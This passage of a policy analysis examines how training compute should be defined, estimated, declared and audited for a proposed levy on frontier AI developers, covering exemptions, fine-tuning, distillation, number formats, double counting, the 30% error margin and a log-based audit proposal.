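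Because the fund needs a fixed sum, other payers would have to cover whatever a firm saved through the exemption. If every firm exempted the same share of its training compute, the rate would rise to compensate and no firm's bill would change. The exemption therefore leaves the industry's total charge unchanged, but it can shift part of that charge from firms that apply the exemption generously to firms that apply it strictly.

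The European Commission excludes evaluation and red-teaming from training compute. This exemption is easier to enforce than one for safety training, because testing doesn't change the model's parameters and an auditor can check whether test outputs were later used for training. A levy could likewise exempt all testing but charge for all training, whatever its purpose. Governments that want more safety training could pay for it directly.

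### Abandoned runs

The final training runs of released models account for a minority of companies' spending on research and development compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. Charging for all R&D compute, rather than only the final runs, would more than double the levy base.

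*Practical Principles* would count discarded runs, and criticises the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, the industry's own guidance, for leaving them out. The Commission's annex excludes computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded branches, arguing that an experiment adds to general knowledge in much the same way as a published paper.

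Suppose a training run planned at 10^27 FLOP goes wrong at 6 × 10^26, and the engineers resume from a copy of the model saved at 4 × 10^26. By the end, the chips have performed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, but only 10^27 of them led to the finished model. Charging for the other 2 × 10^26 would add $1 million to the developer's fee at the example rate, even though that work left nothing to evaluate.

It is therefore better for a levy that funds testing to leave out abandoned work. The rule could count only the operations that led from the starting weights to the finished ones, which an auditor could trace through the saved copies. But the exclusion needs a limit, because a company could train a very large model, declare it a failure and then use it to write training data for a smaller one that it sells. Once a model's output goes into a product, or the company uses the model internally, its training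 compute should count again. This is consistent with the American laws, which cover anyone who has trained a frontier model, whether or not it was released.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models differently.

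Suppose firm C fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. C becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that amount, or 10^26 FLOP. If C can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the Act classes the model as a systemic risk, the limit drops to a third of the Act's own threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is thirty times lower. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause its customers to take on a provider's duties.

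Few modifications used a third of the original model's compute when the Commission wrote the rule, and its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. On the related question of when fine-tuning should count towards a threshold at all, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposed a much lower figure, 15% of the original compute, because performance rose by about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4%. That is a small gain to base a legal threshold on, and the gap between 15% and a third suggests that there is no natural place to set one.

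California's law covers developers that have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to put a model above the threshold. A firm that adds 10^23 FLOP to another company's frontier model therefore seems not to be covered, even though the model itself is above the threshold. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

If a levy adopted the one-third rule, the charge for a modification would jump at the threshold. If C used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nobody would pay for the modification, because C would fall below the threshold and the original developer didn't do the work. If C used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it would become a provider and owe a charge, but the rule doesn't determine how much. A charge on the modification alone would be $550,000. A charge on the whole modified model would be $2.05 million, including $1.5 million for operations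 on which the original developer had already paid the levy.

A levy doesn't need the one-third rule. It can charge each firm for the operations it performs itself on any model above the threshold, and ignore amounts too small to be worth collecting. This also works for open models, since a company that downloads one pays only for the operations it adds. If the company that trained the open model can't be charged, the fund gets nothing for the original training, but this loss doesn't justify charging the company that downloaded the model for operations it didn't perform.

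### Small models distilled from large ones

Epoch AI divides the compute used in distillation into training the large "teacher" model, running it to produce outputs for the small "student" to copy, and training the student. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

If a teacher model is trained with 10^27 FLOP and its student with 3 × 10^25, the student's own run is well below California's threshold. It is also well below New York's, now that the state has dropped its separate test for distilled models. The EU position is unclear. The Commission's annex excludes the compute used to train a parent model, but the guidelines treat a provider's own distilled version as part of the same model as its parent. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from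 Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for distilled variants.

Leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total is a serious gap for a threshold, because a capable model can fall below it and avoid the duties it triggers. The gap matters less for a levy if one company trained both models. That company has already paid $5 million for the teacher and owes another $150,000 for the student, so adding the teacher's compute to the student's bill would charge for it twice. The fund loses money only when the teacher belongs to a company that never paid the levy.

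*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends allowing for up to about a tenfold saving in compute when developers reuse models, which could put the student model at the equivalent of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure might be a reasonable guess at the model's capability, and so a reasonable way to decide whether the law covers it, but a levy based on it would charge for operations that nobody performed.

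### Number formats

Chips can store a number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise, but halving the length typically doubles the number of operations per second. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit. The European Commission therefore counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

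A levy should count every operation equally, whatever the number format. Suppose two companies rent the same chips for the same time and keep them equally busy, but one trains in 16-bit numbers and the other in 8-bit. The second performs twice as many operations and pays twice as much. The higher charge reflects the extra training that went into its model and is not a penalty on efficiency. A discount for short formats would let every developer halve its bill by switching to 8-bit numbers.

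Counting operations becomes harder with extremely short number formats. BitNet, a design that stores each weight in about one bit, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues compare the energy the two kinds of operation use and suggest that the estimated count could fall by a factor of about 38. That would cut Firm B's count from 2 × 10^27 to about 5 × 10^25 and its bill from $10 million to less than $270,000. They rightly recommend counting the operations actually performed, but the factor of 38 compares energy use, not numbers of operations. A levy statute should specify that an addition counts as one operation, however little energy it uses.

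The definition of training compute should also specify how to count the most common step in training, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts this as two operations, to match how chip speeds are usually reported. If a company could count it as one, it could halve the compute it declares.

Some short formats store integers, which have no exponent and so are not floating-point numbers. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so on a literal reading it might leave out most of the arithmetic in a run that mainly used 8-bit integers. The American phrase "integer or floating-point operations" includes that arithmetic, but it also includes the integer operations computers use for other tasks, such as keeping track of where data sits in memory. Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication,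 the multiplying and adding of large tables of numbers. A levy could count only the additions and multiplications in that work, in any number format.

### Charging for the same operations six times

Suppose a company trains a base model with a fraction more than 10^26 FLOP, rounded here to 10^26, and then makes five successors, each by adding 10^25 FLOP of further training directly to the base. Under the American sentence, the count for each successor includes the original run, so each comes to 1.1 × 10^26. The six models together come to

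10^26 + 5 × (1.1 × 10^26) = 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The company's chips performed far fewer operations than that. Counting each operation once gives

10^26 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

If each successor builds on the previous one instead of on the base, the cumulative figure is even higher, although the amount of computing is the same.

| Method | Total | Charge at half a cent per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
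| Cumulative per model, each successor built on the last | 7.5 × 10^26 | $3.75 million |
| Cumulative per model, each successor built on the base | 6.5 × 10^26 | $3.25 million |
| Each operation once | 1.5 × 10^26 | $750,000 |

This problem doesn't show up under current rules because the law applies the 10^26 FLOP threshold to each model separately. All six models exceed it, the base only just. A levy, however, has to add them up. A rival that put 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP into a single model would pay $750,000 under any of these methods, so cumulative counting would charge the first company more than four times as much for the same amount of computing. It would also encourage developers to make a few large releases instead of frequent small updates.

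Anyone who calculated the levy base from public data could make the same mistake. Epoch AI's database of models includes the compute used to pretrain a base model in the total for each model derived from it. Each total is correct for that model, but adding the totals together would count the pretraining compute more than once.

The EU's approach comes closer to what a levy needs. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so the base and its five successors would be one model, with a natural total of 1.5 × 10^26. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that an earlier draft would have let a provider's own modifications create new models, but the final version dropped that provision. *Practical Principles* likewise suggests regulating developers or whole families of models.

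A levy authority could avoid the problem by keeping accounts for each training run instead of each model. Each entry would record who performed the run, how many operations it took and which saved model it started from. The authority would charge for each run once, no matter how many models were later built from it.

The same accounts would also work for combined models. If a developer joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its component networks for each token, the Commission's rule counts 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. For models whose weights a developer merges into a single set, they would instead count any shared base once and add the further training unique to each. Both methods are meant for judging capability, and the total determines whether the combined model crosses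 a threshold. The choice of method hardly affects the charge, because the developer owes it on whichever of the ten runs it hasn't already paid for.

The cumulative figure would still be useful for deciding who pays. None of the five successors' own runs comes near 10^26, so a threshold applied to each run separately would exempt all five, along with any developer that built a large model in small steps. The statute should use cumulative compute for the threshold and count each operation only once for the levy base.

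Under that rule, a developer pays only $50,000 for each successor, against $500,000 for the base. That is too little if a successor needs as much testing as the base did. A separate fee for each model would be a more honest way to cover the shortfall than charging for the base six times.

### Charging once or every year

The authority also has to decide when to charge. It could bill each run once, when training ends. That is simple, but its income would rise and fall with the timing of very large runs.

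Alternatively, it could charge every year for as long as the model stays in use. That fits the EU Act, under which providers of the riskiest models are expected to keep assessing them throughout the models' lives. At a third of the example rate, the company would pay $250,000 a year for the base model and its successors, for a total of $750,000 after three years, or $1.5 million if they stayed in service for six. Developers would have a reason to retire old models early, which might reduce risk a little but would annoy the customers who rely on them.

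A yearly charge also requires a definition of "in use". If a company withdraws a base model but keeps selling its successors, the base model's training run still contributes to products, so it should count toward the charge until the last successor is withdrawn too. A model that a company uses only internally is also in use, although outsiders may be unable to see it. A company that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them, so it could owe the charge forever.

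The authority could avoid most of these problems by charging for each run in three equal yearly instalments, whatever happened to the model afterwards. Its income would be steadier than with a single payment, developers would still pay the full rate only once for each operation, and nobody would have to prove that a model had gone out of service.

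## How training compute is estimated

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. It has the records for both methods, and for ordinary pretraining it should be able to get within a few percent. The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to measure. Outsiders usually lack these records, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, ten or more.

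### Six operations per parameter per token

The European Commission's guidelines call the calculation from size and data the architecture-based approach. For many language models it comes down to one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

The factor of six is the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, they multiply each parameter by an incoming number and add the result to a running total, for two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error in that prediction, takes four more. One multiplication and one addition carry the error back to earlier layers, and another of each calculates how much the parameter should change. If a developer freezes some parameters while fine-tuning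 others, the chips skip the last two operations for the frozen ones, which then take four operations per token.

The guidelines work through several unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. Model G's developer had 61 billion tokens of data and trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the compute estimate 164 times too small.

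### Chips, hours and utilisation

The calculation from chips, which the guidelines call the hardware-based approach, is also a single multiplication:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the training run achieved. Chips never sustain their peak speed for long, because they have to wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%.

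Model H's published description gives 370,000 hours on H100s, a chip made by Nvidia with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The Commission assumed utilisation of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23. The same hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%.

The architecture method casts doubt on the Commission's figure. Model H has one billion parameters, so it would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. None of the other language models in the guidelines trained on more than 36 trillion tokens, and training Model H on that many would have used only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Perhaps the chips ran far below half their peak speed, or spent some of the hours on other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to copy. The Commission used these examples to justify a round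 threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, so a threefold error in one of them did little harm. A levy authority would have to find out what the chips were doing, because such an error could change what a developer owed.

The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example took about 70 million chip-hours, or 117 days on 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. At 20% utilisation the same run would take 140 million chip-hours, and at 60% about 47 million. An authority that knew only the chip-hours could therefore get the compute wrong by a factor of three.

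### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula 6 × P × D is meant for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. For example, training a trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all trillion parameters would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times too high and well over the EU's threshold.

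The simple formula overestimates compute when many of a model's parameters need almost no arithmetic. For the first transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, it gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. The formula's result is more than a third too high because much of that small model was a table for looking up words. Such tables are a much smaller share of the parameters in large models.

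For long texts, the simple formula errs in the other direction and gives too low a figure. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it, and this arithmetic grows with the length of the text rather than the number of parameters. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. But most of that training used passages of about 8,000 tokens and only about 5% used passages of 131,000, so the gap would be larger if the same model were trained on more long passages.

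In a standard transformer, attention adds roughly

(length of text) ÷ (12 × width)

to the cost given by the formula, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. With a width of 16,000, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 4%, while passages of 131,000 add about 68%. A developer that trained mostly on very long passages could leave out 40% of its arithmetic by using the simple formula. The Commission's guidelines have a footnote on when it is safe to ignore attention, but the footnote compares the length of the text with the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically every modern model would pass that test, however long its training texts.

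The extra compute that attention requires also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in September 2026, the time OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models took to start answering grew with the square of the text's length, while for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 it grew almost in proportion to the length. Response time is only indirect evidence about training, but it suggests that one correction for attention won't suit every developer.

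To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets providers leave out these extra operations, and the formula already excludes them.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning causes the largest gap, because the model spends much of its time writing attempts. Writing a token takes a forward pass only, or about two operations per active parameter, and learning from that token takes another six. Suppose the software generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on only one of them. For each token the model learns from, the chips perform 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter. A developer that counted only the tokens used for learning would report 6 of those 26,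 less than a quarter. To calculate the whole amount it needs a record of every token the model generated, including those it discarded:

C ≈ 6 × P × (tokens learned from) + 2 × P × (tokens generated)

How much an error in measuring post-training compute matters depends on the model. Erben and colleagues estimated the compute for one preference-training stage of Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama. The stage processed 150 million tokens. Each token took six operations per parameter for training and two for running a fixed reference copy of the model. The total was about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original Llama model's training compute, so even a large error in measuring this stage would barely change the overall figure.

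Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, spent about 20% of its compute on post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute that developers used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Pre-training, the best-measured part of training, is therefore becoming a smaller share of the total.

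### Errors in the chip count

The calculation from chips avoids most of these problems, because chip-hours are counted the same way whatever design is being trained. Its main weakness is that "utilisation" can mean several things. Monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip was active. A chip can be active 95% of the time while reaching only 40% of its peak speed, so a developer that put 95% into the formula instead of 40% would more than double its count.

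Engineers usually prefer a measure called model FLOP utilisation. They multiply the number of tokens the chips process each second by the operations the model needs per token, then divide by the chips' peak speed. This leaves out recomputation, as the Commission's rule allows. But if a developer gets the operations per token from the simple formula, the hardware method relies on the same parameter count as the architecture method, so the two results will agree even if that count is wrong.

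Utilisation also varies between stages. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chips spend more time waiting for memory than they do in pretraining. If a developer used half its chip-hours for pretraining at 40% utilisation and half for generating text at 10%, its average utilisation would be 25%. Applying the pretraining figure to both stages would overestimate total compute by 60%.

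Mixing chip types causes a smaller error. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 H100s at 45% utilisation and 10,000 older A100s, with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 30%. The Commission's method averages the two peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips, and multiplies by average utilisation. With a plain average utilisation of 37.5%, the method gives 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second for the whole cluster. Adding up the two groups separately gives 5.4 × 10^18, so the Commission's method gives a result about 10% too low. The developer can avoid the error by calculating compute separately for each type of chip, which takes almost no extra work.

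Several jobs can also share one chip. Erben and colleagues point out that developers then can't measure utilisation for each job separately, which makes it hard to leave out work that the rules exclude, such as testing. If the jobs use different number formats, they suggest using the chip's peak speed for the shortest format, which may overestimate the total. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether a model needs scrutiny, but under a levy it could double the count for a company that trained in 16-bit numbers and ran a small 8-bit job alongside.

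### Two estimates and no standard

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. The researchers concluded that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different designs and ways of training. Drivers, compilers and the chips' own instructions all affect how many operations take place, so even a developer with complete records can only approximate its training compute.

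One study recommends that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their average. Its main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex specifies the harmonic mean, but these differ by only about 1.4% when one estimate is 1.4 times the other. A more serious drawback of averaging is that the geometric mean is 18% too high if the lower estimate was right. When two estimates differ by 40%, it is better to find out why than to average them.

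Specialists also disagree about which method to prefer. Erben and colleagues favour estimating from hardware for regulation, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because an estimate from hardware usually requires guessing the utilisation. Much of this disagreement arises because a developer can measure its utilisation, while Epoch normally can't.

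Counting operations from tokens and parameters seems the better main method for a levy. The authority could apply the rules on what to exclude to each stage of training, and a misread utilisation figure would not raise a company's bill. The statute could fix the formula so that every developer uses the same approximation: six operations per active parameter for each token the model learns from, two for each token generated for training, and a stated allowance for attention.

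### The 30% margin

The Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in their "best judgement", "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". It also expects them to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The margin is 30% of the figure the provider reports, not of the true amount. If a provider reports 10^27 FLOP, the true amount may be anywhere from 7 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A provider may therefore report as little as 77% of the true amount (1 ÷ 1.3) or as much as 143% (1 ÷ 0.7), so the margin allows more overreporting than underreporting.

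Firm B, whose true figure is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, could report anything from about 1.5 × 10^27 to 2.9 × 10^27, so its bill at the flat rate could range from $7.7 million to $14.3 million. The margin affects whether a model crosses a threshold only when the model is close to it. Even B's lowest possible figure is about 150 times the EU's threshold, but a provider that had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^24 and appear to fall below it.

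Erben and colleagues propose excusing developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. They also point out that mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 matters little when thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. This tolerance for error is reasonable for thresholds, but under a levy the same mistake would double the developer's bill.

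A levy could use a narrower margin. The Commission allows its margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete, when they can only predict how long the run will take and how well the chips will perform. A levy authority could wait until training ends, when the developer knows how many tokens the model processed and how many parameters it used for each. A small margin would still be sensible to cover the compute used by attention and by stages with poor records.

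### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of AI models, with more than 3,700 entries when it was last updated in November 2026. If a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch tries the same two methods with whatever details are public. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, it knew only that training had taken the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. It assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

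When even the hardware is secret, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It takes other models whose training compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to score on each of many tests, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the scores of the model in question. The estimate depends on the developer being about as efficient as the others. If a company has found a way to get better scores from the same compute, the method will overestimate how much it used.

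Epoch labels its entries by confidence. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges are the same for a model from 2026 as for an older one. For a central estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP they would be:

| Epoch AI's label | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 |
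| Speculative | 31 times either way | About 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 |

Epoch's confidence label covers a model's size and dataset as well as its compute, and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute may be better known than the label implies. But Epoch usually calls estimates speculative when they rest almost entirely on plausible guesses about training time and hardware. One example it gives is GPT-4, for which it had to rely on second-hand reports. In the table, the range for a speculative estimate runs from the EU's threshold to almost a hundred times California's.

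Better information is available about whole companies, but it is of little use for estimating the compute of a single run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the total computing capacity of five leading developers, including what they use for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI also estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which cost $139 million in the earlier example, would be about 1.4% of that, so the total would be similar whether Anthropic had done one such run or several.

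Outsiders can rarely check their estimates against a developer's own statements, but in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate the compute behind its models. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) notes a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

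In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The earlier guess assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. Nesov now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely. The new estimate, calculated with the simple formula, is about a quarter of the old one and falls below the American threshold, which the old one exceeded. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement and had no new information about the models' size or data.

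At about the same time, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also released the pretraining losses of the company's models since the first Claude, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it normally falls as training compute rises. It also falls when a developer finds better data or methods, so outsiders can't convert it into FLOP without knowing how efficient the training was. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but said it can't see their figures, which the leading laboratories keep secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's disclosure gave an upper limit on training compute for most of its models but no total for any.

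## How declared figures are reported and checked

Developers have to give the European Commission information about their training compute, but California and New York don't require this. No authority appears to check such figures routinely. An auditor with access to a company's training records could probably check the figures accurately enough to base a levy on them. Checks based on summaries, cloud bills or electricity meters could miss an understatement of a quarter, and sometimes of a half.

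### What developers declare now

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider has to include "the information necessary to demonstrate" this. Providers of general-purpose models, including models below the threshold, must also keep technical documentation covering the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. Providers don't have to publish this documentation, but Erben and colleagues explain that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request it.

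A notification is usually a forecast. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers send it when they commit resources to pretraining, at most two weeks before the run starts. By then they know how many chips they will use, what utilisation to expect, how much data they have, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. A levy authority would need another declaration when training ends, which it could compare with the forecast. If firm B forecast 2 × 10^27 FLOP and later declared 1.5 × 10^27, it would have to explain which planned chips or weeks of training it hadn't used.

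California and New York instead require frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate text list the same contents: the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither this list nor New York's list for the disclosure statement includes training compute. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false compute figure wouldn't obviously count as one.

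If the New York office added training compute to its disclosure form, the public might be able to request the figures. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal-use risks from the state's public-records law, but it has no such exemption for disclosure statements, so keeping a compute figure confidential would depend on the law's general exemption for trade secrets.

Developers voluntarily disclose little about their training compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues noted that, of the companies that had released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. Leading American laboratories appear to have published no total compute figure for any particular 2026 model. Anthropic has given an upper limit for most of its Claude models, which is more than most rivals have disclosed, but a levy authority couldn't calculate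 a bill from it.

### Why a levy rewards understatement at every size

When compute serves only as a threshold, a false figure helps a developer only if its true figure is close to that threshold. Firm B, at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, would have to hide more than 95% of its training compute to escape California's duties. Under the flat rate, B saves $100,000 for every 1% it leaves out, so it has a reason to settle every doubtful question in its own favour, even if it never lies outright.

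The saving is smaller if the fund has to raise a fixed sum. Suppose firms A and B must pay $11 million between them, and B understates its compute by a quarter, declaring 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The authority divides the $11 million over less declared compute, so the rate per FLOP rises. B pays $9.7 million instead of $10 million, and A pays $1.3 million instead of $1 million. If A understates by a quarter and B declares accurately, A saves about $230,000, nearly a quarter of its bill. With a fixed total, a small payer therefore gains proportionally more from cheating than a dominant one, and each firm has a reason to watch the other's declarations because the other's understatement raises its own bill.

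Penalties must be large enough to make up for the false declarations that the authority misses. If it catches one in four and collects the shortfall plus a fine, the fine must exceed three times the shortfall for cheating to lose money on average. At the flat rate, B saves $2.5 million by understating its compute by a quarter, so the fine would have to be more than $7.5 million. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information would take almost seven years to reach $2.5 million. The EU Act's maximum fine, which also applies to misleading information given to the Commission, is 3% of turnover, which would be $270 million on B's revenue of $9 billion.

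### Itemised and signed declarations

The least intrusive check is to have the developer itemise its figure and a named executive sign it, then test whether the parts agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between a provider's hardware-based and parameter-based compute estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is only weak evidence of misreporting.

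Checking declared compute against chip-hours is too loose for a levy. Suppose B's 2 × 10^27 FLOP took 1.4 billion hours on H100 chips, a utilisation of about 40%. If B reports the hours truthfully but declares 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, its utilisation appears to be 30%, or 20% if it declares 10^27. All three utilisation figures are within the normal range for language models, and the lowest declaration would cut B's bill by $5 million.

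Parameter and token counts are easier to check. An auditor can work out the number of active parameters from the saved model and its settings, and the number of tokens from the training log. A run of one million steps at 16 million tokens per step processes 16 trillion tokens, whatever the utilisation.

A signature makes somebody answerable for a declared figure, though it doesn't guarantee that the figure is accurate. Many engineers work on a large run, and a company that understated its compute would need all of them to keep quiet. Erben and colleagues point out that the EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but they leave open whether compute reporting needs extra protection. A levy law could extend the same protection to anyone who reports a false declaration.

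These records are commercially sensitive. A rival could learn a good deal about how a company trains its models from its parameter and token counts, and Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute. A company's bill can also reveal how much compute it used. If the rate is public and the authority publishes B's payment of $10 million, anyone can work out that B used 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the fund's total is fixed, A can work out B's figure from its own bill. If A pays $1 million of an $11 million fund for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, B must have paid the other $10 million and declared 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

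The EU's documentation duty, which is already law, is a partial version of this check. The Act doesn't clearly require a separate figure for each stage of training, and the Commission doesn't use the figures to charge anyone.

### Auditing the logs: Dean and Larsen's proposal

An auditor learns more from the records that a company's computers generate as they work. Dean and Larsen proposed a procedure for auditing these records in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). They want AI companies to slow down by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable, and the audits would let outsiders confirm that a company had done so.

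Under the proposal, the company logs the chip-hours, chip type and time of every workload on its chips, and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference also include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for research also include the code and datasets, and link to any other jobs the research started.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100 hours, and estimates how much of its capacity was idle. Staff and AI classifiers sort the workloads by whether they improve capabilities. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19% and idle chips account for 7%.

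A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. The published report has to explain how the company and auditor arrived at the figures, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as not improving capabilities. Projects that used more compute are more likely to be selected.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure would work against a company with a strong reason to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. The 6% figure is a design estimate, and no company appears to have adopted the system. In a post of the same title on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

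They also note that better reporting wouldn't stop executives from lying, staff from hiding work from their own leadership, or a company from using computing power that its logs don't cover. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect the liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves.

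A 6% error would be acceptable in a levy if it applied to each developer's bill. For B, it would be plus or minus $600,000. But the audit covers everything a company does with its chips, not just training. A company with a million H100s has 336 million chip-hours available every two weeks. If the 6% is a share of that total, about 20 million chip-hours could be in the wrong category. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for a training run of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the EU's threshold.

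The logs also count chip-hours, so an auditor would still need each job's utilisation to convert them to FLOP.

Much of the logging would still be useful. A levy based on training compute requires a compute total for each model, or for each training run if several models share a run, and Dean and Larsen's entries include some of the data an auditor would need to calculate that total.

| Needed for a levy | In Dean and Larsen's logs |
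|---|---|
| Chip-hours and type of chip for each job | Yes |
| Tokens generated by inference, and whether they fed into training | Yes |
| Tokens processed in training | No, though the log records the code and datasets |
| Model that a training job produced | No; only inference and monitoring entries name a model |
| Saved model from which the run started | No |
| Whether the company abandoned the run | No |

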